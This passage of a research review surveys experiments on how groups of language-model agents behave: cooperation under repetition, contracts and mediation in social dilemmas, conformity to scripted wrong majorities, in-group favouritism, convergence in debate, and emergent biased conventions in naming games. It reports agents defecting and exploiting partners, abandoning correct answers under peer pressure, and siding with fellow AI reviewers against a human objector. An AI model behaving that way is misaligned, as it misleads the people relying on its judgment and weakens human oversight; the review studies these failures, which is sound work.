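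|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Mediation and contracts did best on average, although repetition beat both in the trust game. Their advantage probably comes from making the final decision easy. Under a good contract, an agent only has to compare two numbers, whereas under repetition it has to predict how a particular partner will react over many rounds. One good proposal can also serve the whole group, so weaker models benefit from stronger ones. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made full cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. Contracts beat mediation mainly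 because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator.

These results depend on somebody enforcing the contract and on the mediator following its published plan, both of which the program guarantees in *CoopEval*. Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had cooperated. Both versions of Gemini scored more than the 1.5 points they would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

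Reputation did worst, and more information made it worse. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet, so they weren't rewarding good behaviour. By contrast, most agents in the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues helped others, possibly because they received messages about a donor's conduct, while the agents in *CoopEval* had to interpret raw records.

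Gemini 3 Flash was tested with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, it had to give its decision with no explanation. Under repetition, it earned 65% of the possible gain without reasoning and 63% with it. Under mediation, it earned 85% without reasoning and 87% with it. Reasoning made no obvious difference once the rules rewarded cooperation, though these averages have wide error margins and payoffs aren't the same as cooperation rates.

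### When successful strategies spread

People who deploy agents will tend to switch to whichever ones earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching, starting with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied every model's share by exp(0.1 × its average payoff) and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step.

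Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average payoff from 7% to 2% of the possible gain, as GPT-4o's remaining cooperation disappeared. With repetition, the average rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediation and contracts it reached about 100%. Models that cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation earned more, and the others lost their share. The models didn't learn during the simulation, which only reweighted a table of payoffs measured over three repetitions of each match-up. It therefore can't show how agents would behave if developers trained them to exploit these mechanisms.

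Willis and colleagues reached a much darker result with larger groups. As described earlier, their models write strategies that run as programs, under either a selfish or a collective instruction. The researchers simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, play 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and sometimes copy a more successful peer. The probability of copying is

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(peer's payoff − own payoff)))

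with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one who earned 0.1 more about 52% of the time. Even this mild pressure led the larger groups to settle on mostly selfish strategies and low payoffs for everyone.

Group size and anonymity probably explain why selection helped in one study and hurt in the other. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, because the games in both studies involve repeated play. In *CoopEval*, two or three players can see who defected and respond. Players in the large groups see only how many others cooperated, so an agent that stops contributing in protest punishes cooperators along with defectors. A contributor also gets less back in a large group. In the public goods game used by Willis and colleagues, each contributed point returns 2/n to the contributor, which is 0.50 points in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group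 of 64.

### Shared resources and shared risks

A shared resource adds another difficulty, because defecting today leaves less for tomorrow. In *GovSim*, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents had to manage such a resource, and most groups failed to sustain cooperation. Researchers later repeated the experiment in several languages.

The resource game by Willis and colleagues is simple enough to work out exactly. A stock S, such as a forest, starts at its capacity k. In each round, a restrained player takes S/2n and a greedy one takes S/n. If a fraction c of the players show restraint, the stock left after the harvest is S′ = cS/2, and it then regrows to

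S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k)

up to the limit k. If everyone shows restraint, half the stock remains and it grows back completely. Setting the new stock equal to the old one gives the level at which it settles:

S/k = (3 − 2/c) / c

This is positive only if c is greater than 2/3. If a third or more of the players are always greedy, the stock shrinks towards zero. With one greedy player in four, it settles at 44% of capacity.

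The formula also shows why large groups are harder to govern. With the researchers' settings, a player earns about 40 points over 20 rounds if everyone always shows restraint. A single greedy player earns only about 46 in a group of 4, because it soon damages its own harvest. In a group of 64 it earns about 79, because its effect on the stock is tiny, but the resource collapses if a third of the group copies it.

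In a collective-risk game, the group avoids a disaster if enough members contribute. Willis and colleagues set the threshold at half the group. Everyone receives 2 points if the group meets it, and those who don't contribute keep 1 extra point. A group can do well in this game without its members adapting to each other. If half the agents always contribute and the rest never do, the group meets the threshold in every round without any unnecessary contributions, even if no agent looks at the history.

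Agents that choose at random can succeed almost as often. If each agent contributes with a fixed probability of 60%, a group of 4 meets the threshold in 82% of rounds and a group of 64 in about 96%. The larger group succeeds more often only because random variation averages out across more agents. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that agents are reciprocating, negotiating or learning.

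To find out whether agents adapt to one another, researchers have to vary what the others do. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all 5,461 possible histories of up to six rounds in a four-player game and recorded how often it cooperated after each. A strategy that gives the same answer after every history isn't responding to the other players. For agents that call a model in every round, researchers can use a sample of histories from other runs instead. If these agents contribute just as often after seeing a group that failed as after seeing one that succeeded, their own group's success doesn't come from mutual adjustment.

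## Testing whether agents give in to a wrong majority

The right answer to a factual question, unlike an agent's payoff in a game, doesn't depend on what other agents do, so researchers can tell when an agent has followed its peers into a mistake. Most of their experiments adapt one from the 1950s, in which the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a participant among several actors and asked everyone which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials, all the actors named the same wrong line before the participant's turn, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

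### The scripted majority

The version for language models has four steps:

1. The model answers each question alone.
2. The program separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
3. For each question the model got right, a new prompt repeats the question and adds the answers of several peers, who all name the same wrong option. The program writes these answers, and no other model takes part.
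4. The model answers again, and the program compares its two answers.

Soffer and colleagues scripted the peers' answers because live peers would make different mistakes from trial to trial, which would vary the pressure on the model. The model receives the answers as text whether the peers are scripted or live. The test compares the model's responses to two versions of a prompt. The model doesn't see its own first answer, so it isn't literally changing its mind. A model may also recognise Asch's line test from its training text, which is one reason to use ordinary exam questions.

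Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, added the reverse test, in which all the peers give the right answer to a question the model got wrong. They define three rates:

- **Resistance** is the share of right answers that the model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong one.
- **Conformity** is the share of right answers that it gives up for the peers' wrong one.
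- **Receptivity** is the share of wrong answers that it gives up for the peers' right one.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and gets 70 right.

| Model alone | Peers | Questions | Keeps its answer | Takes the peers' answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 54 | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 11 | 18 | 1 |

Its resistance is 54/70 = 77%, its conformity 14/70 = 20% and its receptivity 18/30 = 60%. Some researchers count every new error as conformity, which would give 16/70 = 23% here, so rates from different studies are not always comparable.

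Lucky guesses inflate conformity rates on multiple-choice tests, because a model abandons a guess more easily than an answer it can reliably get right. The 23 open-weight models tested by Hussain and Nielbo averaged 36.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options. A model that could reliably answer 16% of the questions and guessed the rest would get about that score, and more than half its right answers would be luck. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 34.4% of these on GPQA, compared with 54.8% of all right answers.

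### Group size, unanimity and source

The next table shows average conformity for the same 23 models. All of them answered without written reasoning except one, in which it cannot be turned off. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers and no options to choose from.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
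| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When the models gave up a correct MMLU answer because four peers gave the same wrong one, they chose the peers' answer 83.6% of the time. If the longer prompt had only confused them, they would have chosen it about a third of the time, since each question has three wrong options.

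Conformity varied widely between models, from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU with four wrong peers. Models that knew more tended to conform less (r = −0.64), while size made no difference once models from many families were compared. Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty. Giving a reason made them slightly more persuasive on average, but only with about half the models. Longer arguments may have more effect. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads its peers' views and decides for the group. Its accuracy fell when more peers opposed it, when those peers were more capable, and when their arguments were longer.

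An earlier benchmark, BenchForm, also tests whether a group's track record matters. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built it from 3,299 reasoning questions and five protocols. In Raw, the model answers alone. In Correct Guidance and Wrong Guidance, six peers answer first, all correctly or all incorrectly, respectively. In Trust, the peers are right for several rounds and wrong in the last. Doubt reverses this order. The largest models from each of five series, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, gave up an average of 23.5% of their right answers under Wrong Guidance and 31.3% under Trust, so a good record made a wrong group more persuasive on average.

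The highest rate was 47.2%, under the Doubt protocol. Weng and colleagues call this conformity too, but in these cases the model dropped a correct answer that all its peers were also giving. That is closer to the opposite of conformity, so averaging it with the results from the other protocols would mix two different failures.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used pictures instead of exam questions. They asked 12 open models which of two coloured squares matched a third, and kept only pictures that a model always got right when alone. They then read the probability of the wrong answer directly from the model's scores, so the models could not deliberate. In most models this probability kept rising as the number of wrong peers grew towards ten, sometimes to almost 100%. In a few larger models it levelled off after three or four wrong peers,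 as it does in people.

The same study tested social impact theory, under which conformity depends on the number, strength (such as authority) and closeness of the sources of influence. Models conformed more to peers labelled as scientists, judges or police officers than to unlabelled participants, and less to those labelled as children or chatbots. They also conformed more to peers who shared their assigned nationality, or even just an arbitrary group letter, and less to peers described as far away or as having answered long ago.

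Results differ on whether a single dissenter reduces conformity. In Bellina and colleagues' experiment, conformity dropped markedly when a fifth of the peers were right. Hussain and Nielbo found a smaller drop with one right peer in four, and almost none when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, so the drop came from the right answer rather than the broken unanimity. With one right peer in seven, Soffer and colleagues found no effect on average (13.3% without the dissenter, 14.1% with it). Their small and medium-sized models mostly kept the wrong answer until right answers were close to a majority. In BenchForm, a lone dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate under the Trust protocol from 30.0% to 39.9%. Differences in the share of right peers may explain part of the variation, but the tasks and models also differed.

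### Why refusing to yield is not a cure

A model that never changes its answer has 100% resistance and 0% receptivity. It would score perfectly in an experiment with only wrong peers, but it would be useless in a team whose members should correct each other. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured how six remedies for conformity affect both rates. Without any remedy, resistance on MMLU was 74.9% and receptivity was 59.6%.

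| Remedy | Resistance (points) | Receptivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate: one peer gives a third answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation: ignore how others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona: act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
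| Reasoning first: work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The five remedies without written reasoning fall close to one downward line, so the ones that make the model more resistant to a wrong group generally make it less receptive to a right one. A right group and a wrong group look the same in the prompt, so an instruction to discount peers makes the model discount both. This happened even with Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid the problem.

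Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on who is usually right. Take only the questions on which the agent and its peers disagree and one side is right, and let p be the share in which it is the agent. Reflection changes the agent's accuracy on these questions by

7.9p − 15.3(1 − p)

points, which is positive only if p is above 0.66. An agent that is right in fewer than two-thirds of its disagreements would do better without the instruction.

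"Reflection" is a misleading name here, because the model had to answer with a single letter and could not reconsider in writing. The original version in BenchForm gave the model an extra turn to check its answer. That raised the share of questions on which Llama3-70B stayed right under both Trust and Doubt from 28.6% to 68.5%, but it also raised the rate at which Qwen2-72B gave in under Trust from 30.5% to 45.0%.

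Reasoning first is the only remedy in the table that raised both resistance and receptivity, although neither gain is statistically significant across all of MMLU. The gains came from 20 subjects in which a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, where resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that mainly require recall, neither changed much. Reasoning first raised resistance but lowered receptivity on GPQA (by 4.7 and 10.0 points) and SimpleQA (by 5.9 and 7.3 points), much as the other remedies did.

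Peers may have contributed little to the gain in receptivity. The program sorted questions by the model's answers without reasoning, so a model that later reached the right answer by reasoning counted as receptive even if it ignored its peers. Testing the models with reasoning but without peers would show how many of their mistakes they correct on their own.

### Yielding to better information, or to avoid conflict

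Psychologists distinguish two reasons to conform. In informational conformity, a person follows the group because it may know better. In normative conformity, a person follows the group to avoid conflict or disapproval, perhaps while still believing their original answer. Tests with right answers can't easily separate the two, because a model that switches may have treated its peers' answers as evidence.

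Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, removed the right answer. Each of six models took the role of a member of a 20-person meeting voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues preferred the other. The researchers then changed one sentence at a time:

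- The ballot was named or secret. Colleagues' preferences carry the same information either way, so any extra conformity in a named ballot points to social pressure.
- The vote would or would not count in a performance review.
- The colleagues were permanent teammates or people the model would never work with again.
- The colleagues had or had not seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Extra conformity to those who had seen it points to informational influence.

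Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this but conformed much more when the vote counted in a performance review. Five models conformed more to colleagues who had seen the room. Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of the changes. Most models therefore showed both kinds of conformity, but in very different proportions.

The 120 repetitions per condition make these results look more certain than they are. Three models ran at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt mostly reproduces the same answer, so the effective sample is closer to the number of different prompts. Bellina and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used 100 differently worded pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair saying that other participants would see the model's answer and the other saying they would not. Most of their models conformed more when the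 answer was public, even though the colour task had an obvious right answer.

Having agents answer in secret should therefore reduce normative conformity, but it can't stop them from trusting a group that is wrong. Neither study varied the models' reasoning, so it is unclear whether deliberation makes them less likely to agree just to avoid conflict. The votes also can't show whether a model that yields still represents its first view internally.

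### What chain of thought does to conformity and group loyalty

Soffer and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting halved conformity across their 12 models and nine tasks. They also tested whether models favour their own group, which they defined in three ways: an arbitrary Group Blue against Group Green, AI assistants against humans, and the model's own family against GPT models. The table shows the average result across the three.

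| Who gives the wrong answer | Answer-only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled peers | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with one right peer from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with one right peer from the own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

In the answer-only setup, models adopted wrong answers more often from their own group and less often from the other group. When an outsider gave the right answer, conformity to their own group's mistake rose to 21.4%. This could matter when a human reviewer objects to something that several AI reviewers have approved. Models also conformed more to AI assistants than to unlabelled peers, whereas Bellina and colleagues found less conformity to chatbots. The results probably differ because Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was itself an AI assistant, which made the AI peers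 its own group.

With chain of thought, most of these effects were no longer statistically significant. A small preference remained for the arbitrary colour groups, and the model still conformed less to the other group's error when a peer from its own group answered correctly.

Some of this improvement comes from the lower baseline with chain of thought. A wrong majority from the model's own group was 26% more persuasive in the answer-only setup (16.7 against 13.3) and 21% more persuasive with chain of thought (8.1 against 6.7), so reasoning barely changed favouritism towards the own group in relative terms. Reasoning did weaken distrust of outsiders, which reduced conformity by 43% in the answer-only setup and by 16% with chain of thought. It also nearly eliminated the backfire effect.

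The chain-of-thought prompt told models to "State your answer clearly with your reasoning", so some may have answered first and justified the answer afterwards. That would make the measured effect of reasoning too small. The experiment used only wrong majorities, but chain of thought can lower acceptance of correct ones too. It did so in work by Qu, Fu and Hu, cited by Soffer and colleagues, and in Hussain and Nielbo's tests on GPQA and SimpleQA.

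### Agents that grow alike in a real exchange

Scripted peers never reply, so these tests can't show what happens when reasoning agents influence each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let agents answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own in two further rounds. The title refers to an old finding that people in larger teams contribute less each. To measure something similar in agents, the paper converts a team of N into an effective team size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information:

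N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between agents, which the study measures as the share of pairs that give the same answer. N_eff equals N if no pair agrees and 1 if every pair agrees, regardless of team size.

After debate on 724 hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was 0.983 for five agents running on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and 0.911 for five running on Qwen2.5-7B, which has no such mode. The formula gives

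5 / (1 + 4 × 0.983) = 1.01 and 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.911) = 1.08

so either team provided little more information than one agent. (The paper lists 1.02 and 1.12, apparently because it calculates these from the entropy of the answers, another measure of their variety.) More agents would hardly help. If ρ stays at 0.911, even an unlimited team has an effective size of only 1/0.911 = 1.10.

The two models differ in more than thinking, so the comparison doesn't show that thinking made the answers more alike. They come from different generations, and when working alone, Qwen3-8B answered 87.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accurate agents agree more even without any contact. Two independent agents would both be right on 76% of questions if each had an accuracy of 87.2%, but on only 31% if each had an accuracy of 55.6%. Qwen2.5-7B also had to write a rationale for each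 answer, so it wasn't an answer-only baseline. Running Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off would be a much better control.

Debate may not have made Qwen2.5-7B's agents more alike on these questions. Their agreement was already about 0.97 before they read each other's answers, since copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. A control condition, in which agents reread only their own previous answer, gives a better comparison. With five agents, 8.0% of pairs of thinking-model agents still disagreed in the control condition, compared with 1.7% after debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, 12.1% of pairs disagreed in the control condition and 8.9% after debate. Seeing other agents' answers was therefore associated with about four-fifths less disagreement in the thinking model and about a quarter less in Qwen2.5-7B.

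The clearest loss of independence appeared in Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic problems with free-form numerical answers. Thirty agents had an effective team size of 6.10 when they reread their own answers and 1.79 when they debated. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2% with rereading and to 26.4% with debate, so most of the gain came from a second attempt rather than from interacting with other agents.

Diversity isn't enough to make a team accurate. Mixing three model families raised a team's largest possible effective size on the multiple-choice questions from about 1.2 to 1.9, but mixed teams of thirty scored 44.5%, compared with 57.9% for Qwen2.5-7B alone.

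### How both results can hold

Soffer and colleagues measured how often a model switches from a right answer to a scripted wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how similar agents' answers are after a real exchange, whether or not they are right. Reasoning can make a model less likely to switch to the scripted answer, but it can also make agents' answers more similar after a real exchange.

Suppose four of five agents start with the right answer and one starts with a wrong one. Six of the ten pairs agree, so ρ is 0.6 and the effective team size is 5/3.4 = 1.47. If all five end up with the right answer, the effective size falls to 1. The team has lost its diversity but become more accurate, and no agent has given in to a wrong majority. The effective size falls by the same amount if four agents start with the same wrong answer and persuade the fifth to give up the right one.

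An agent that resists scripted errors may also have little protection against errors it shares with its peers. Hussain and Nielbo's program picked the wrong option on multiple-choice questions without regard to how plausible it was. Peers running on the same model as the agent tend to make mistakes that are plausible to that model, and the agent may make the same mistakes through its own reasoning, without conforming to anyone.

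Researchers can distinguish these cases in a live exchange by saving each agent's first answer and counting changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested ten Qwen2.5-7B agents and found that, on the multiple-choice questions, agents with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority's answer 89% of the time, while agents with a correct answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 60% of the time. On the arithmetic problems, the rates were 79% and 24%. Counting the same changes for one model with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning agents converge because they correct each other or because they spread mistakes.

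Separating the effect of evidence from that of status also requires keeping the evidence the same and changing only its source. Das and Roy (2026) did this in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* with live agents from four model families. High-status agents received extra weight mainly when their evidence was weak or wrong. Giving more competent agents more influence improved the group's accuracy, while concentrating influence on less competent agents reduced it as the exchange went on.

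## Testing whether a population settles on a shared choice

A convention has no right answer, so researchers test whether a population settles on one option, which option it settles on, and what it takes to make the population switch.

### The naming game, step by step

The standard experiment is the naming game, as in the earlier example with the letters F and J. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name at the same time. They gain 100 points each if the names match and lose 50 each if they don't. Both remember the meeting, and the program picks the next pair. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, so they have no incentive to seek agreement across the whole population.

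In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with 24 agents, ten letters as names and a memory of five meetings. For a version with only the letters Q and M, they published how likely Llama-3.1-70B is to pick each letter after the most common short histories. The example below uses these probabilities to trace by hand a small game in which four agents meet three times each. The percentages show how likely each choice was, given what the agent remembered.

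| Meeting | First agent | Second agent | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Q (49%) | B: M (51%) | No |
| 2 | C: M (51%) | D: M (51%) | Yes |
| 3 | A: M (95%) | C: M (99%) | Yes |
| 4 | B: Q (99.5%) | D: M (99%) | No |
| 5 | B: M (85%) | C: M (99.9%) | Yes |
| 6 | A: M (100%) | D: Q (84%) | No |

The first choices are nearly random. After that, agents mostly keep a letter that has just worked and drop one that has just failed. D gives up M after a single failure, just as the other three are settling on it. But D's next partner will probably say M, and another failure or two should bring D back to M.

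Switching after a failure works because partners change. If A and B had met again right after their first meeting, both would probably have switched, and they would have matched only about 5% of the time.

### Biases that no single agent shows

Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and populations of every model settled on a single letter, three of the four within 15 population rounds. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

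With the whole alphabet available, populations always settled on A, whereas they would have settled on each letter about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. Individual agents already preferred A, but individual preference can't explain every case. When the researchers offered ten letters without A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2-70B showed no significant preference in their first choices, yet their populations settled on some letters more often than others.

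In the two-letter game, such a bias can arise from how the model responds to past rounds. Llama-3.1-70B picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices, which is not significantly different from half. By the third meeting, it picked M 56.3% of the time on average across the eight main histories. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, it picked M 55% of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would pick Q 55% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped, but it did so only 15% of the time. These two histories, in which the agent failed to match its partner twice, account for nearly four-fifths of the tilt towards M.

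Asking each agent once before any contact is useful for finding initial leanings, but it would miss this bias. A better check is to give the model pairs of mirrored histories and see whether its answers are mirrored too.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a convention can be overturned. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed quarter of the group can overturn a convention. In these populations, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the starting letter. The letter that agents were more likely to settle on when they started with no convention was harder to replace. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the other letter without any committed agents.

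The lowest threshold, 2%, needs some caution. It comes from Llama-3-70B, which the researchers tested with 48 agents and a memory of three meetings instead of 24 agents and five meetings. In a population of 48, 2% is a single committed agent, and the shorter memory may itself make a convention easier to overturn.

### Why larger populations are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* extends this work to eleven pairs of socially loaded words, four models and a wide range of population sizes. Stored policies, read from each model in advance, made it possible to simulate thousands of agents. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can do three different things to a bias:

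- It can amplify it. Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" when they had no memory, and their populations did so more strongly.
- It can create one. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but most of their populations settled on "African".
- It can reverse it. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

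Which word a population favours also depends on the model. All four models had nearly the same individual leaning between "her" and "his", but populations of two models favoured "her" and those of the other two favoured "his".

Population size affects how predictable the result is. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" grew as follows:

| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
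|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

With three agents, a lucky first match can decide the whole run. With a thousand, early luck averages out and the small asymmetries in how agents respond to their histories decide the outcome. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with one equation for each possible memory k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

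Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term covers agents leaving memory k, and the second covers agents switching to it. The equation contains no randomness, so populations that start the same way always end the same way.

The population size at which outcomes became fully predictable ranged from 2 agents (Llama 3.1, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B, "Black" and "White"). However, large Llama 3.1 populations often never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

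These populations all started with empty memories. Their outcomes were predictable, but that doesn't make them inevitable or irreversible. For some models and word pairs, the equations show that consensus on either word is stable, so a large population that already used the less favoured word would keep using it.

Population size also affects comparisons between reasoning setups. If deliberation slightly changes how agents respond to failure, it may shift the outcome by a few percentage points in a population of ten, but make a population of a thousand switch from always choosing one word to always choosing the other. Testing only one size could therefore make the effect look negligible or overwhelming.

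### Measuring the pull of the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about the population one partner at a time. In the fifty-agent experiment in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, each agent has no memory and sees every current choice except its own. The preprint shows how to summarise each model's behaviour in a single number.

Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for consensus. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely follows the curve

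P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent ignores the others and picks at random. If 60% of the others choose the first option, an agent picks it 60% of the time at β = 1 and 77% of the time at β = 3.

When the lead m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each update multiplies the lead by about β. A small lead therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

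Full consensus requires more than that. Even when everyone agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). A population of N agents then has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when

β > ½ ln N

which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also gets weaker as the list of other agents gets longer, so each model has a largest group that can still reach consensus in a reasonable time.

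| Model | Largest group reaching consensus | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 (largest size tested) | Above 3.5 |

The GPT-4 Turbo estimate is the least certain of the first three because the time 1,000 agents take to agree comes from a single run.

The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. With β = 1.7, the curve predicts that about 96% of agents share one option at any moment. Because the agents have no memory, the other 4% are likely to rejoin the majority at their next turn, so they are not a faction. The claim in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that a group that grows too large starts to split into two factions, each sticking to its decision, is therefore misleading. In one experiment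 groups did split, but only because the program divided any group that had not fully agreed.

The agents only read a list of choices, though the results are often compared with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 people with whom a person is thought to be able to maintain relationships. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that the results don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

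Larger groups find it harder to agree in this experiment, while in the naming game they still agree and become more predictable. This is probably because a larger population gives De Marzo's agents a longer list to respond to, but a naming-game agent still sees only its last five meetings.

### How a group gets stuck on the option its members like less

The first curve assumes that agents have no preference between the options, which is why the researchers used meaningless letters and swapped them at random. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of mostly political positions instead, such as mandatory or voluntary voting. They added a bias h to the curve:

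P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

A positive h makes an agent act as if the first option had more supporters than it does. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks the first option 69% of the time, and a population that starts evenly split ends up almost entirely on that option.

The same population can also get stuck on the second option. In a large population, the average choice stops changing when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With these numbers the equation has three solutions:

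| m | Share on the second option | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1% | Stable: the group stays on the preferred option |
| −0.43 | 71% | Unstable: the tipping point |
| −0.87 | 94% | Stable: the group stays on the other option |

If more than about 71% of agents start on the second option, the majority's influence outweighs each agent's preference for the first, which it would choose more often if it saw an even split. The share choosing the second option then moves to 94% and stays there.

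This is possible only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. Stronger conformity can therefore keep a group stuck on a choice that goes against a stronger preference.

The simulations matched this prediction. Fifty agents running on Gemma 3 27B preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when 90% started on "biological sex classification", almost every run ended there. The same model always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", because its bias was too strong for the group to get stuck on the less preferred option. Groups can get stuck this way on more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues also tested 20 random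 pairs per model, starting 95% of agents on the less preferred option, and the formula separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the preferred one.

Temporarily adding agents can push a group into such a state. The researchers added stubborn agents that never change their choice, then removed them. When they added 35 stubborn agents to the 50 ordinary ones, the Gemma group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that choice after the stubborn agents were gone. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. The agents have no memory, but the current choices of the others preserve the effect of what happened before. For a pair of choices on renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

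With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the researchers' equations imply that 20 stubborn agents are enough to tip 50 ordinary ones away from the option they prefer, while 3 are enough to tip them back. The paper reports that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. The equations give thresholds this low for tipping a group against its preference only when β is below about 1.5. Strongly conforming groups are harder to tip, but they can stay stuck on one option despite a stronger preference for the other.

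The experiment that traced this effect in detail raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in small stages, and the group had 50 steps to adjust in most stages. The paper defines a step as one agent's update, which would give each of the 50 agents only one turn on average. Groups that had not finished adjusting would also produce different results on the way up and the way down. The runs that started at 95% are better evidence because they don't depend on the length of these stages.

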